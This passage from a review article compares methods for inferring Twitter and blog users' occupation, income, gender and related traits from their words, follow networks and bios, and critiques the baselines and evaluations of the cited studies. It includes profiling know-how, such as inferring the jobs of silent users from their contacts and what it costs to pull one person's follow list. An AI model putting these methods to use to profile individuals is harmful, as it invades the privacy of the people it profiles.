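| Network | 0.863 | 0.474 | 0.613 |
| All language features | 0.770 | 0.647 | 0.643 |
| Only class-typical words | 0.733 | 0.445 | 0.619 |
| Only general topics | 0.674 | 0.613 | 0.620 |
| Only task-specific topics | 0.761 | 0.642 | 0.636 |
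| Everything | 0.889 | 0.655 | 0.761 |

The party results look best, but their baseline is higher than the paper suggests. It describes the two parties as equally represented, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. However, its recall and accuracy figures are consistent only if about 64% of the users were Democrats. Always answering "Democrat" would then be right 64% of the time. Predictions from tweeting behaviour were less accurate than that, and predictions from language alone beat it by 13 points rather than 27.

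Network features predicted party so well because Democrats follow Democratic politicians and Republicans follow Republican ones. The three most useful features overall were whether a user followed particular accounts. The users had also signed up to a directory under a party label, and Cohen and Ruths later found that accuracy drops steeply for ordinary users. The network scores for the other two tasks are not fairly comparable, because the system used only replies and retweets for those tasks.

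The ethnicity classifier did only somewhat better than chance. Its precision of 0.646 and recall of 0.665 imply that it was right about 65% of the time, whereas always answering "yes" would be right 50% of the time when half the users belong to the class. F1 alone doesn't show this improvement, because the classifier scored 0.655 and always answering "yes" would score 0.667. Pennacchiotti and Popescu explain that other groups had long since adopted many of the words and celebrities once typical of African American users.

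For predicting who follows Starbucks, profile features alone did nearly as well as all the features combined, and the most useful one was the ratio of followers to accounts followed. Pennacchiotti and Popescu suggest that the chain's followers are mostly looking for information, perhaps deals and coupons. A simpler explanation is that someone who follows 2,000 accounts is more likely to follow Starbucks than someone who follows 20.

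Language features were useful in all three tasks, and task-specific topics beat all the other types on party and ethnicity. These results don't show how well the system would predict occupation, which has many classes and no equivalent of a party leader whom everyone in the class follows.

"TF-IDF with gradient boosting" is therefore a later simplification. The version Davoudi and colleagues built in 2026, which scored 55.84% on 18 occupational groups, keeps the boosting but replaces all four kinds of features with TF-IDF weights from the tweets. Pennacchiotti and Popescu thought little of plain word counts, so they would presumably have expected this change to make the predictions worse. But studies that did predict jobs give some reason to think individual words work well.

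### Eight kinds of job from LinkedIn skills

In *What the Language You Tweet Says About Your Occupation* (2016), Hu, Xiao and colleagues directly compared words with topics. They found 9,800 people who had linked their Twitter and LinkedIn accounts to the profile site about.me and had posted at least 2,000 tweets in English.

Hu and colleagues grouped people by occupation using the skills that their LinkedIn contacts had endorsed. They didn't trust the industry that people list on LinkedIn, because the professors in their own department variously gave it as computer science, higher education or research. They ran a topic model to find groups of skills that tend to occur together. MySQL, CSS and JavaScript formed one group, which they named "software engineer". They kept the eight groups with at least 300 people: marketing, administrator, start-up, editor and writer, software engineer, office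 clerk, public relations and designer.

Some of these names fit their groups only loosely. The "office clerk" group is defined by skills such as Microsoft Word, Excel and customer service, and the words most typical of its members include "semester", "studying" and "homework". Hu and colleagues interpret these words as showing a strong interest in education, but it seems more likely that many of these people were students who had few other skills to list.

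The classifier used TF-IDF weights for 18,082 words and about 18,800 phrases. Hu and colleagues had removed any term used by more than 95% or fewer than 10% of users. This rule would have excluded both "good" and "patients" in the nurse's example. Dropping rare terms removes personal details such as dogs' names, but it also removes the vocabulary of small professions.

They ran a separate yes-or-no test for each job, with equal numbers of people who did and didn't have it. The average F1 was 0.78. Software engineers were easiest to recognise, with 87% precision and 86% recall, and office clerks were hardest, at 73% for both. Words and phrases did better than either 2,000 topics or a standard dictionary of 92 language categories, and adding the topics and categories to them helped only slightly. Pennacchiotti and Popescu had assumed the opposite, although the two studies predicted different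 things.

The topic model gave each person a share of every job, and Hu and colleagues kept only people with a share above 80% for one job. This made the test easier because it excluded people whose work combines several jobs, such as their own example of a product manager who is 70% manager and 30% programmer.

Testing on equal numbers of people inside and outside an occupation also inflates precision. The figures for software engineers imply that the classifier mislabeled about 13% of everyone else as software engineers. If only 5% of users were software engineers, a group of 1,000 would include 50 of them. The classifier would find 43 but also mislabel about 122 other users, and its precision would fall from 87% to 26%.

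### Bloggers and their industries

In *Predicting the Industry of Users on Social Media*, Pappas and Mihalcea (2016) studied blogs rather than tweets. They collected 22,880 American users of Blogger who had chosen one of 39 industries for their profile. They merged similar industries and dropped vague ones such as education, which left 14.

The study's headline accuracy of 64.3% comes from a system that read both blog posts and profile fields, including the field where users state their occupation. From blog posts alone, accuracy was 53.4%, compared with 18.9% for always guessing technology, the largest industry. The occupation field was more informative than all of a user's posts. A classifier that read only that field scored 56.6% on the users Pappas and Mihalcea had set aside for tuning, even though more than a quarter of them had left it empty.

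The method for the posts was very simple. It counted words and applied naive Bayes, which works out how probable the user's words would be in each industry as if each word were independent of the rest. Before that, Pappas and Mihalcea ranked the words by

$$\text{AFR}(w) = \max_{i} \frac{P(w \mid i)}{P(w)}$$

which is high for a word that is much more common in one industry $i$ than overall. Dropping the lowest-ranked 10% of words gave the best results, but the gain over keeping them all was small. Most words seem to carry a little information about a person's industry.

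How they combined the posts with the profile mattered far more. Putting all the words into one long list gave an accuracy of about 54.5%, hardly better than the posts alone, probably because the few words in the occupation field made little difference among thousands from the blog. Training a separate classifier on each source, then another on their predictions, raised accuracy to 65.3% on the same users.

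Industry also differs from occupation. A cleaner and a director at the same bank work in the same industry, but the British occupational classification puts them in groups 9 and 1.

### Celebrities

The largest test of word-based methods was a 2019 competition run by PAN, a series of shared tasks on analysing who wrote a text. Teams had to predict the gender, birth year, fame and occupation of celebrities from their tweets. Wiegmann, Stein and Potthast (2019) describe the data and results in *Overview of the Celebrity Profiling Task at PAN 2019*. They matched verified Twitter accounts to Wikidata entries, which gave them 48,335 people with an average of 2,181 tweets each, and sorted 1,379 listed occupations into eight classes.

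The winners, Radivchev, Nikolov and Lambova, took 500 random tweets per celebrity, calculated TF-IDF weights for the 10,000 most frequent two-word sequences, and trained a support vector machine on those weights to predict occupation. It correctly classified 75.7% of the 14,499 test celebrities, with a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points. Always answering "sports" would have been correct for 40.0%.

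Its macro F1, which counts every class equally, was much lower at 0.515. The scores for the separate classes explain why.

| Class | Winner's F1 |
|---|---|
| Sports | 0.895 |
| Performer | 0.785 |
| Politics | 0.740 |
| Creator (writers, designers and others) | 0.572 |
| Science and education | 0.320 |
| Religious | 0.272 |
| Manager | 0.229 |
| Professional (cooks, plumbers and others) | 0.214 |

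The three easiest classes each have an obvious subject, but managers have none in common, since one may run a record label and another an oil company. The hardest classes also had far fewer members, and Wiegmann and colleagues attribute the difficulty to both problems. They think the leading teams did better on small classes partly because they adjusted their training for the imbalance.

Two teams in the competition tried early language models. One used ULMFiT, a neural model that learns from general text before it learns the task. The organisers ran it only on a smaller test of 956 celebrities, because it took eight minutes per person. Its occupation accuracy there was 70.4%, against 75.7% for the winner, though its macro F1 was slightly higher (0.481 against 0.461). The other team tried BERT, the best-known pretrained model of the time, and found it uncompetitive with word weights.

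### A 97.3% that isn't about users

Ciplak and Yildiz (2024), in *Occupational groups prediction in Turkish Twitter data by using machine learning algorithms*, report the highest score of these studies with 36 occupational groups. They chose 304 accounts by hand and left out people who stated a profession but rarely tweeted about it. They then deleted greetings, congratulations and hundreds of other words and phrases they judged uninformative, and removed any tweet with fewer than four words left.

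They joined the remaining tweets into bundles of ten from the same occupation and used a classifier to label each bundle. Logistic regression on plain word counts labeled 97.3% of the bundles correctly, while the best model for single tweets labeled 77.4% correctly. Word counts did better than TF-IDF in 11 of the 12 pairs of models that differed only in which of the two they used.

Ciplak and Yildiz's test doesn't support their conclusion that ten tweets are enough to identify an account's occupational group with 97.3% probability. They divided the bundles at random into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and they describe no step that kept an account's tweets together. An average account supplied nearly 1,800 tweets, so the classifier would normally have been trained on about 1,600 of them and tested on the rest. It could succeed by recognising the account. For example,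 the event organisers' tweets in the paper advertise circumcision parties and henna nights, and a company that repeats its name or city in every advertisement is easy to recognise without knowing anything about event organisers in general. A fair test would use accounts left out of training, but with about eight accounts per group, few could be left out.

*Occupation Prediction from Twitter Data* (İzdaş, İskifoğlu and Diri, 2025) also classified small groups of Turkish tweets. Logistic regression reached 88% on pairs of tweets, and pretrained BERT models reached 89%.

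### Why the percentages can't be ranked

Ciplak and Yildiz compare their 97.3% with earlier results in a table and say their method was more successful than most. The table includes the 52.7% that Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues scored in 2015 and a 95% from a classifier that identified health workers from their bios. These percentages measure different things, so ranking them doesn't show which method is better.

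| Study | What the classifier labelled | Choices | Score | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues | Users with a job title in their bio, from tweets | 9 | 52.7% accuracy | 34.4% |
| Hu and colleagues | Users with a clear-cut skill profile, from tweets | 2, for each of 8 jobs | 0.78 F1 | 50% accuracy |
| Pappas and Mihalcea | Bloggers, from posts | 14 | 53.4% accuracy | 18.9% |
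| Pappas and Mihalcea | Bloggers, from posts and profile | 14 | 64.3% accuracy | 18.9% |
| Wiegmann and colleagues (winning team) | Celebrities, from tweets | 8 | 75.7% accuracy | 40.0% |
| Ciplak and Yildiz | Bundles of ten tweets | 36 | 97.3% accuracy | Not given |

Avir's *Twitter Job Title Prediction* (2019), a project summary, reports 54% accuracy for a neural network with TF-IDF features on 1,314 users. This result isn't directly comparable with the 2015 study's, although both use nine categories, because Avir's categories came from grouping the job titles on Wikipedia pages. The users were therefore people with a Wikipedia page, and the data also included their bios. The summary gives no majority baseline, and 54% would be poor if half the users were in one category but very good if the categories were equal in size.

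Adjusting for guessing makes the accuracies a little easier to compare. The 2015 classifier made 28% fewer errors than always guessing the largest class would have, since (52.7 − 34.4) / (100 − 34.4) = 0.28. The same calculation gives 60% for the PAN winner and 43% for the blog posts, although the accuracy on the blog posts is less than a point from the 2015 classifier's. But the adjustment accounts only for the size of the largest class, not for the fact that a footballer's tweets are mostly about football, while an electrician's may be about anything.

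A different list of classes can also change the score without any improvement in the method. According to PAN's *Celebrity Profiling 2020* (2020), a simple baseline that used short word sequences from the celebrities' own tweets scored 0.700 on occupation, above the previous year's winning score of 0.515. Random guessing scored 0.250 in 2020 and 0.152 in 2019, so the new task evidently had fewer classes. After the first competition, the organisers had said they would consider dropping two of the hardest classes, "religious" and "professional".

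Comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons between studies, because the users, classes and scoring stay the same. Words did better than topics in Hu and colleagues' test, and word weights did better than the neural models of 2019 in the PAN results. Neither result gives much support to gradient boosting. One PAN team, Martinc, Škrlj and Pollak, tried it alongside support vector machines, random forests and logistic regression, all on TF-IDF features, and chose logistic regression. Ciplak and Yildiz mention a 2019 study by Margaret Kern and colleagues that predicted jobs with boosting at over 70% accuracy, but its features were personality scores estimated from tweets, not the words themselves.

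## Do a user's contacts reveal the job better than the user's words?

On the 5,191-user data set, classifiers that used the list of accounts a user follows did at least as well as those that used tweets, and the best of them did clearly better. Such a list can also help when a user never tweets, which leaves a text classifier with no input. For example, a nurse may follow a nursing union, a hospital and a dozen colleagues, which suggests a job in health care.

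### Why contacts carry information

Homophily is the tendency of similar people to have more contact with each other than dissimilar people do. *Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001), a review of decades of research, separates it into two parts. Baseline homophily comes from the sizes of the groups. If a third of all users are professionals, then about a third of anyone's contacts would be professionals if people chose them at random. Inbreeding homophily is any similarity beyond that. Only this second part helps a classifier, because random contacts would have about the same mix of occupations for every user.

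According to the review, race and ethnicity divide people's networks most, followed by age, religion, education, occupation and gender, in roughly that order. In one of the studies it covers, having similar jobs mattered less for best friends than for second and third friends. That is encouraging for inferring jobs from Twitter contacts, since many of the people a user follows are not close friends.

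In *Predicting Social Status via Social Networks*, Fu, Xie and colleagues (2016) compared the jobs of linked and unlinked users on Sina Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. Two users who followed each other belonged to the same broad job group 48.3% of the time, compared with 28.7% for users with no link. The figure was almost as high, 46.8%, when only one user followed the other.

The obvious way to use this is to guess a user's job from the jobs of friends. Fu and colleagues calculated a weighted average,

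$$\hat{Q}_u = \frac{\sum_v f(u,v)\, Q_v}{\sum_v f(u,v)}$$

where $Q_v$ holds the probabilities that friend $v$ belongs to each job group and $f(u,v)$ is the estimated strength of the tie. Suppose the nurse has two friends who are professionals, with strengths of 0.9 and 0.6, and one who works in a shop, with a strength of 0.5. The probability that the nurse is a professional is then 1.5 / 2.0 = 0.75. The program repeats the calculation for all users until the values settle, so a label can spread to friends of friends.

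This worked rather poorly for occupation. It placed 39.9% of users in the right one of seven groups, while guessing "professional" for everyone would have been right for about 32%. One likely reason is that the researchers knew the jobs of only 10,582 people in a network of 3.4 million, so most users had few or no friends with a known job. The Twitter studies avoided this problem by learning which accounts people in each occupation tend to follow, which doesn't require knowing who runs those accounts.

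### Turning a follow network into sentences

Aletras and Chamberlain downloaded the list of accounts that each of their 4,625 users followed. The lists contained 3,925,702 different accounts, of which they kept the 53,199 that at least ten users followed.

Aletras and Chamberlain then converted the network into sequences of accounts, which can be processed like sentences. A program starts at one account, moves to a randomly chosen neighbour, and continues for 80 steps, recording every account it visits. It ignores the direction of a follow, so it can move from the nurse to a nursing union and then to another of the union's followers. One such random walk might begin "nurse, union, midwife, hospital charity, paramedic". They then applied skip-gram, a method for producing word embeddings, to these sequences, treating accounts as words. Accounts that often appear near each other on the walks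 get similar lists of 32 numbers, known as graph embeddings.

The walks automatically favour shared accounts that are unusual. Suppose the nurse follows 100 accounts, including a nursing union with 20 followers in the network and a pop star with 1,000. The probability of moving from the nurse through the union to one particular midwife is

$$\frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{20} = \frac{1}{2{,}000}$$

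while the probability of reaching the midwife through the pop star is 1/100 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 100,000. Sharing the union therefore brings the two users together 50 times as often as sharing the star. TF-IDF similarly gives more weight to a word that few people use.

Aletras and Chamberlain trained the same three kinds of classifier as the 2015 study on the 200 word clusters, the graph embeddings, and both together. Always guessing the largest class would have been right 35.0% of the time.

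| Features | Logistic regression | Support vector machine | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text (word clusters) | 46.57% | 49.47% | 49.64% |
| Network (graph embeddings) | 46.24% | 50.14% | 50.44% |
| Both | 48.84% | 52.00% | 51.46% |

The network's lead over text was tiny. With the Gaussian process it was 0.8 percentage points, or about 37 of the 4,625 users, and with logistic regression text did slightly better. The paper marks neither of the network's leads as statistically significant. It does mark as significant the two best results that combined network and text, and the higher of them, 52.00%, means about 109 more correct predictions than the best text model. Contacts and words evidently fail on different users. For example, a nurse who tweets only about football may follow several hospitals, while another who follows mainly celebrities may complain about night shifts.

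The network had a larger advantage in predicting income. The best text model was wrong by £9,528 on average and the best network model by £9,048, on incomes that averaged about £32,700. Adding the text to the network left the error almost unchanged, at £9,072. But the data set uses the average 2013 pay for each user's occupation rather than income the user reported, so the income test is largely the occupation test with a different way of scoring mistakes.

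### Letting each account borrow from its neighbours

Pan and colleagues collected the users' followers, the accounts those users followed, and the bios of all these contacts. They left out the labelled users' own bios, which stated their occupations. After dropping most accounts with few links to the labelled users, they had a network of 34,630 accounts and 586,303 links.

Only 2,550 of the 4,557 labelled users had a direct link to another labelled user. The others were connected through accounts they had in common. Two nurses who follow the same union may never have met, so the results depend partly on shared interests, not just on homophily among friends.

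The team's main model was a graph convolutional network (GCN), a neural network that repeatedly mixes each account's features with those of its neighbours. One update is

$$X^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\hat{A} X^{(l)} W^{(l)} + b^{(l)}\right), \qquad \hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}(A + I)\tilde{D}^{-1/2}$$

Each row of $X^{(l)}$ holds one account's features after $l$ updates. The matrix $A$ has a 1 for every pair of linked accounts, and adding the identity matrix $I$ links each account to itself. The diagonal of $\tilde{D}$ holds each account's link count, including the link to itself. The network learns the weights $W^{(l)}$ and $b^{(l)}$, and $\sigma$ typically replaces negative numbers with zero. The formula multiplies a neighbour's features by $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, where $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the two accounts' link counts, so an account with thousands of links has less influence on each neighbour.

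Take a network of three users in which the nurse has links to a physiotherapist and a paramedic, who have no link to each other. There are two features, whether the bio mentions health and whether it mentions football. The nurse's bio is hidden, so both of the nurse's features are 0. The physiotherapist has (1, 0), and the paramedic, who also likes football, has (1, 1). Counting the links to themselves, the nurse has three links and the others have two each. The nurse's features become

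$$\tfrac{1}{3}(0, 0) + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{6}}(1, 0) + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{6}}(1, 1) \approx (0.82,\ 0.41)$$

Suppose that, for health jobs, the network has learned weights of 2 for health and −1 for football, and that $b$ is 0.

| User | Features before | Features after mixing | Score for health jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | (0, 0) | (0.82, 0.41) | 2 × 0.82 − 0.41 ≈ 1.22 |
| Physiotherapist | (1, 0) | (0.50, 0) | 1.00 |
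| Paramedic | (1, 1) | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.50 |

The nurse started with no information and ended with the highest score, which came entirely from the other two. A second update would add information from contacts of contacts. Pan and colleagues used three updates. The last one produced a probability for each of the nine major groups, and training adjusted the weights to fit the users with known jobs.

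Another version removed the bios and gave each account only its own identity as a feature. The network can then learn separate weights for every account, so it can learn that following a particular union points to group 2 without any description of the union.

The table shows the better of logistic regression and a support vector machine for each set of features, followed by the two GCNs.

| Information | Accuracy |
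|---|---|
| Tweets, as the 200 word clusters of 2015 | 52.6% |
| Tweets, as counts of 5,000 words | 54.6% |
| Word clusters plus graph embeddings of followed accounts | 55.0% |
| Graph embeddings of followers and followed accounts | 55.3% |
| Contacts' bios | 56.6% |
| Contacts' bios plus graph embeddings | 57.5% |
| GCN with links and contacts' bios | 59.9% |
| GCN with links only | 61.0% |

The links were the most useful source of information. The links-only GCN beat the 2015 word clusters by 8.4 percentage points, or about 38 people in a test set of roughly 456, which is too many to attribute to chance. Smaller gaps in the table mean little, since one point is fewer than five people. For example, the GCN scored lower when bios were added, but that doesn't show that bios make its predictions worse. Pan and colleagues suspect that the GCN had trouble using them because the labelled users'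 own bios were blank. For 11% of the test users, only one of the two GCNs was right, so the bios probably added some useful information.

Contacts' bios also predicted occupation slightly better than the user's own tweets. Pan and colleagues suggest that this is because people write bios more carefully than tweets. A simpler explanation is that many bios name a job. The researchers had hidden a nurse's own job title, for example, but not the job titles in the bios of the nurse's colleagues.

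The size of the network's advantage is harder to judge, because the tweets were never tested in a comparable neural network. The same kind of follow data scored 55.3% as graph embeddings and 61.0% in the GCN, so nearly six points depended on how the model used the links. A stronger text model might have closed some of the gap. The users also stated their jobs in their bios, and such people may follow more colleagues and professional bodies than people who use Twitter only for fun.

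Using the network of contacts greatly reduced the labelling needed. When trained on a tenth of the training users, about 365 people, the GCN with bios roughly matched the text models trained on all of them.

### What other people call a user

Contacts also provide text about a user. Twitter lets people sort accounts into named lists, and if strangers have put someone on lists called "photography" or "photographers", that person is quite likely to work as a photographer. Wagner, Asur and Hailpern (2013), in *Religious Politicians and Creative Photographers*, tested how useful such lists are. They used 7,121 users who had registered themselves in the WeFollow directory and trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each of 13 professional areas, such as health, politics and music.

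They compared four kinds of features:

- what the user writes about, measured by words and topics
- how the user writes, measured by word categories, parts of speech and readability
- how the user behaves, for example how often the user shares links
- what others say, measured mainly by the names and descriptions of lists that include the user, plus the topics that the user's closest contacts discuss

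With all the features together, the AUC was at least 0.9 for every area except business. The most useful features were what the user wrote and how they wrote it. What others said about the user was surprisingly weak, with an AUC below 0.6 for business, health, politicians and writers (guessing would score 0.5). Half the users were on at least 75 lists, so lack of data can't be the explanation. Wagner and colleagues note that list names can be vague or personal, such as "great people" or "my family".

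The paper also tested the classifiers on newly registered users who had not risen to the top of the directory. For these users, writing style worked best in most areas, while topics and words were much less useful than before. The exception was photographers, for whom what others said worked best. The paper's introduction claims more broadly that what others say reveals more than what users say themselves, but the results support this for personality labels such as "creative" and not for professions.

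"Style" is a somewhat misleading name for the winning features. Many come from LIWC, a dictionary that sorts words into psychological and topical categories. The most informative features include LIWC's health words for people in health care, money words for people in finance and hearing words for musicians. These are closer to subject matter than to style. Like the word clusters of 2015, they may have carried over to new users because a broad category such as health still applies when individual words change.

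Wagner and colleagues had follower counts but not full follow lists, so their study doesn't contradict the results from follow networks. Users choose whom to follow, often for work-related reasons, whereas list names depend on what other people find notable.

### Stronger baselines and silent users

Davoudi and colleagues compare language models with three classical baselines that use only tweets. On the British data, the strongest classical systems used contacts. Adding contacts to the 2015 word clusters improved predictions in both network studies, and the best network model used no text. The rebuilt TF-IDF baseline also omits the network features of its 2011 original. Beating these baselines therefore shows that a language model predicts jobs from tweets better than classical methods do, but not that it outperforms the best classical systems.

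The network results mean that posting nothing only partly protects people from having their occupation inferred. Aletras and Chamberlain say their method can label inactive users, and they cite earlier research in which only about two thirds of Twitter users had posted at least twice. But everyone in the data had posted at least 50 tweets, so neither they nor Pan and colleagues tested inactive users. People who never post may also follow fewer accounts or choose them differently, so accuracy for them could be well below 61%.

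Other studies support the general concern but did not test occupation. Gayo-Avello (2010), in *All liaisons are dangerous when all your friends are known to us*, spread known labels through the follow links of 1.8 million Twitter users and reported precision above 95% for religion and politics. But the political labels covered 2,040 Republicans and only 248 Democrats, so always answering "Republican" would have been right 89% of the time.

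*Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity* (2017) estimates that a person's contacts provide 95% of the accuracy theoretically possible in predicting that person's posts, and that eight or nine contacts are about as informative as the person's own posts. The review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) gives the underlying limits as 60.8% and 64.0%. These are theoretical limits on predicting online activity, so they don't show how often a classifier would get somebody's job right.

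People who upload their phone contacts to Twitter can expose acquaintances who have no account. *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network* (Garcia, Goel and colleagues, 2018) predicted where people outside Twitter lived from what their contacts on Twitter had shared. Half of the predictions were within 72 km of the person's actual location, and they were more accurate for people with more contacts there. The study also found some evidence that the contacts could predict the non-users' biographical details.

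### Who can still get the data

Inferring occupation from a user's contacts requires follow lists, which have become harder to obtain. Researchers in the 2010s downloaded them through Twitter's programming interface (API). After Elon Musk bought the company, it sharply restricted the API and then sold subscriptions to it for up to several thousand dollars (Onizuka, *Vous voulez publier automatiquement un lien sur X ?*, 2026). In February 2026, X began charging by use and effectively ended free access except for apps that serve the public good, according to Roboin's *X shifts API to Pay-Per-Use; free plan effectively discontinued* (2026).

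X now lists a price of $0.010 for each follower or followed account and $0.005 for each post. *X API Followers Cost* (Akdogan, 2026) gave the same follower price in November. At these rates, the 3.9 million accounts in Aletras and Chamberlain's study would cost at least $39,000, and the 10.8 million tweets in the 2015 data would cost about $54,000. The prices are a much bigger obstacle to research on thousands of users than to investigating one. For a person who follows 500 accounts, the list costs $5 and 3,200 of their tweets cost $16.

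European researchers may get another route to X's data through the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to give researchers access. Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan for meeting its obligations. X has until January 2027 to carry out the plan. It is also fighting the €120 million fine that the Commission imposed in late 2025 for breaking EU digital rules. Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, report that the US government is supporting X's attempt to have the EU's General Court annul the case.

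## Which other traits were predicted, and how well?

Researchers were predicting gender, age and politics from tweets several years before the 2015 occupation study, often with the same kinds of classifier. *How well can machine learning predict demographics of social media users?* (Cesare, Grant and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 91 studies of bloggers and social media users. Gender was the most common trait, predicted in 71 of the studies, followed by age in 44 and race or ethnicity in 20.

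### Gender and age

In *Classifying Latent User Attributes in Twitter* (2010), one of the earliest Twitter studies, Delip Rao and colleagues predicted gender, age, regional origin and political orientation. They used stacked support vector machines, in which one classifier learns from the outputs of others. To find men and women, they looked for users connected to fraternities, sororities or hygiene products for one sex. Later papers give the number of users in the gender data as either 500 or 1,000.

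A classifier using only words and short phrases identified gender with 68.7% accuracy, and adding hand-picked features of writing style raised this to 72.3%. Women used more emoticons, ellipses and lengthened words such as "nooo waaay". The only words strongly linked to men were affirmations such as "yeah". *Gender Prediction in Social Media* (2014) reports that Rao and colleagues found no relationship between gender and a user's network, whereas later studies did find one for occupation.

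Burger, Henderson and colleagues (2011) had far more data for *Discriminating Gender on Twitter*. Many Twitter users linked to a blog whose profile page made them choose their gender from a menu. By following these links, the researchers labelled about 184,000 users without reading their tweets. They checked 1,000 users by hand, and in the 136 cases where both the blog and the Twitter bio indicated a gender, the two always agreed.

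Their features recorded whether a user had ever written a particular word, pair of words or string of up to five characters. These 15.6 million features were too many for most software of the time, so the researchers used Balanced Winnow. This algorithm goes through the users one at a time and raises or lowers the relevant weights by multiplying them when it misclassifies a user or classifies one correctly by only a small margin.

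| What the classifier read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (always "female") | 54.9% |
| One tweet | 67.8% |
| Bio | 71.2% |
| All tweets collected from the user (22 on average) | 75.5% |
| Username | 77.1% |
| Full name | 89.1% |
| Tweets, bio, username and full name | 92.0% |

A user's name was more informative about gender than all of the user's tweets. Names reveal little about occupation, so the headline accuracy of 92% for gender isn't a fair standard for occupation classifiers that use only tweets.

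Each cue in the tweets was only a weak sign of gender. The most informative was the exclamation mark, which supplied about 2% of the information needed to determine a user's gender. Women made up 60% of the people who used it, compared with 55% of all users. The classifier did well by adding up thousands of such cues, which human readers find hard to do. Burger and colleagues paid five online workers to read each user's tweets and guess the user's gender. The majority vote was right 65.7% of the time, ten points lower than the classifier.

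In *Using Conceptual Class Attributes to Characterize Social Media Users*, Bergsma and Van Durme (2013) looked for more direct evidence. People rarely tweet "I have a wife", but they often mention "my wife". The researchers collected phrases from the web such as "the waitress's necklace" and "the dictator's former mistress", and used PMI to find possessions and relations associated with women or men. They then removed unsuitable ones by hand, leaving about 1,000, including "maiden name", "purse" and "beard".

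Bergsma and Van Durme tested the idea on part of the blog-linked data, keeping only users with at least 40 English tweets after removing retweets and tweets with links. A classifier trained on the words and usernames of 2,282 users scored 84.0%, compared with 60.9% for always answering "female". Letting a phrase such as "my wife" overrule the classifier raised the score only to 84.7%. The phrases were more useful for automatically labelling new training users, and training with 789,285 of these users cut the remaining errors by about a fifth. The rule misclassifies a woman who mentions her wife. It could also extend to some jobs, as the researchers suggest for doctors, though "my patients" would not distinguish a doctor from a nurse.

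In the studies that Cesare and colleagues reviewed, accuracy for gender averaged 83% and ranged from 65% to 99%. One study achieved 71.4% using only the colours of a user's profile. For age, the average F1 fell from 0.91 with two age bands to 0.73 with three and 0.71 with four. Most of the studies put everyone above a cutoff between 30 and 40 in a single band, so they could not distinguish mid-career workers from pensioners.

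### Income that is really average pay

The best-known Twitter study of income derived each user's income from their occupation, although the two ought to be separate traits because people with the same job can earn very different amounts. *Studying User Income through Language, Behaviour and Affect in Social Media* (Preoţiuc-Pietro, Volkova and colleagues, 2015) reused the 5,191 users from the occupation data, whose actual earnings were not known, and gave each user the average British pay in 2013 for their minor occupational group. Production managers and directors got £50,952, draughtspersons and related technicians £29,167, and hairdressers and related workers £10,793.

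Every hairdresser in the data therefore has the same income, whether they work full time or one day a week. The team also assigned British pay figures to users outside Britain, because it did not filter people by location.

The 55 minor groups give at most 55 different incomes, so a program given each user's group could look up the pay in a table and make no errors. Predicting these incomes, as Aletras and Chamberlain later did from contacts, is therefore a form of occupation prediction in which a mistake counts for more when the two jobs differ more in pay. Mistaking a tailor for a factory packer gives an error of £1,084, although the jobs are in major groups 5 and 9, while mistaking a production manager for a hairdresser gives an error of £40,159.

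The team tried five sets of features and then combined the models trained on each. These are the results with a Gaussian process.

| Features | Number | Correlation with assigned income | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tweet statistics, such as the share with links | 10 | 0.355 | £11,456 |
| Traits guessed from the text, such as gender and education | 15 | 0.364 | £10,110 |
| Emotions in the tweets | 9 | 0.371 | £10,980 |
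| Profile statistics, such as follower counts | 8 | 0.372 | £11,291 |
| Word clusters | 200 | 0.608 | £9,621 |
| All five combined | – | 0.633 | £9,535 |

The correlation between predicted and assigned incomes is 0.633, where 1 means that they rise together in a perfect straight line and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The predictions therefore account for about 40% of the variation in assigned income (0.633 squared is 0.40). Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues call this high accuracy, but the average error is nearly 30% of the average income and only about £1,900 smaller than the error from the ten simple tweet statistics.

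The correlation with people's real earnings would probably be lower. Suppose a person's earnings are $y = m + e$, where $m$ is the average for the occupation and $e$ is how far the person is above or below it. If the prediction $p$ contains no information about $e$, then

$$\text{corr}(p, y) = \text{corr}(p, m) \times \frac{\sigma_m}{\sigma_y}$$

where $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_y$ are the standard deviations of occupational averages and of individual earnings. If differences between occupations made up half the variance in earnings, the correlation would fall from 0.633 to $0.633 \times \sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.45$, and the predictions would account for 20% of the variation. The half is only an illustration. The team say that pay varies little within minor groups, which would make the fall smaller. Tweets might also contain clues about $e$, such as complaints about rent or photographs of a second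 home, but a model trained on occupational averages has no way to learn what they mean.

The same problem affects the study's comparison of men's and women's incomes. Users whom the program took to be women had 79% of the average income of users it took to be men. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues see the agreement between this figure and official pay gaps in Britain and the United States as support for their data. However, they assigned the same income to everyone in a minor group, so the data can't contain a pay gap between men and women in the same group. The whole difference comes from the program identifying more women in lower-paid occupations.

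The account statistics did better at predicting income than similar ones did in the occupation study, where they failed to beat the majority baseline. But the studies used different measures, so this doesn't show that account statistics reveal income better than jobs. The correlation used for income can improve when a feature moves many predictions slightly in the right direction, while the accuracy used for occupation changes only if a feature makes some class other than "professional" look most likely.

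The topics most closely linked to income resembled those for occupation. Better-paid groups wrote more about politics, charities and business, and lower-paid groups used more swear words. The abstract presents greater anger among high earners as a novel finding. But the share of angry tweets differed by only about a quarter of a percentage point between the 1,000 users with the highest assigned incomes and the 1,000 with the lowest, compared with nine points for neutral tweets.

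### Socioeconomic status, with the bio included

A year later, several of the same researchers predicted a broader trait. In *Inferring the Socioeconomic Status of Social Media Users*, Lampos, Aletras and colleagues sorted 1,342 Twitter users into upper (710), middle (318) and lower (314) status. They again started from the job in the bio, found its code in the British SOC, and converted that code to a status using a government table, so this trait is also a regrouping of occupations.

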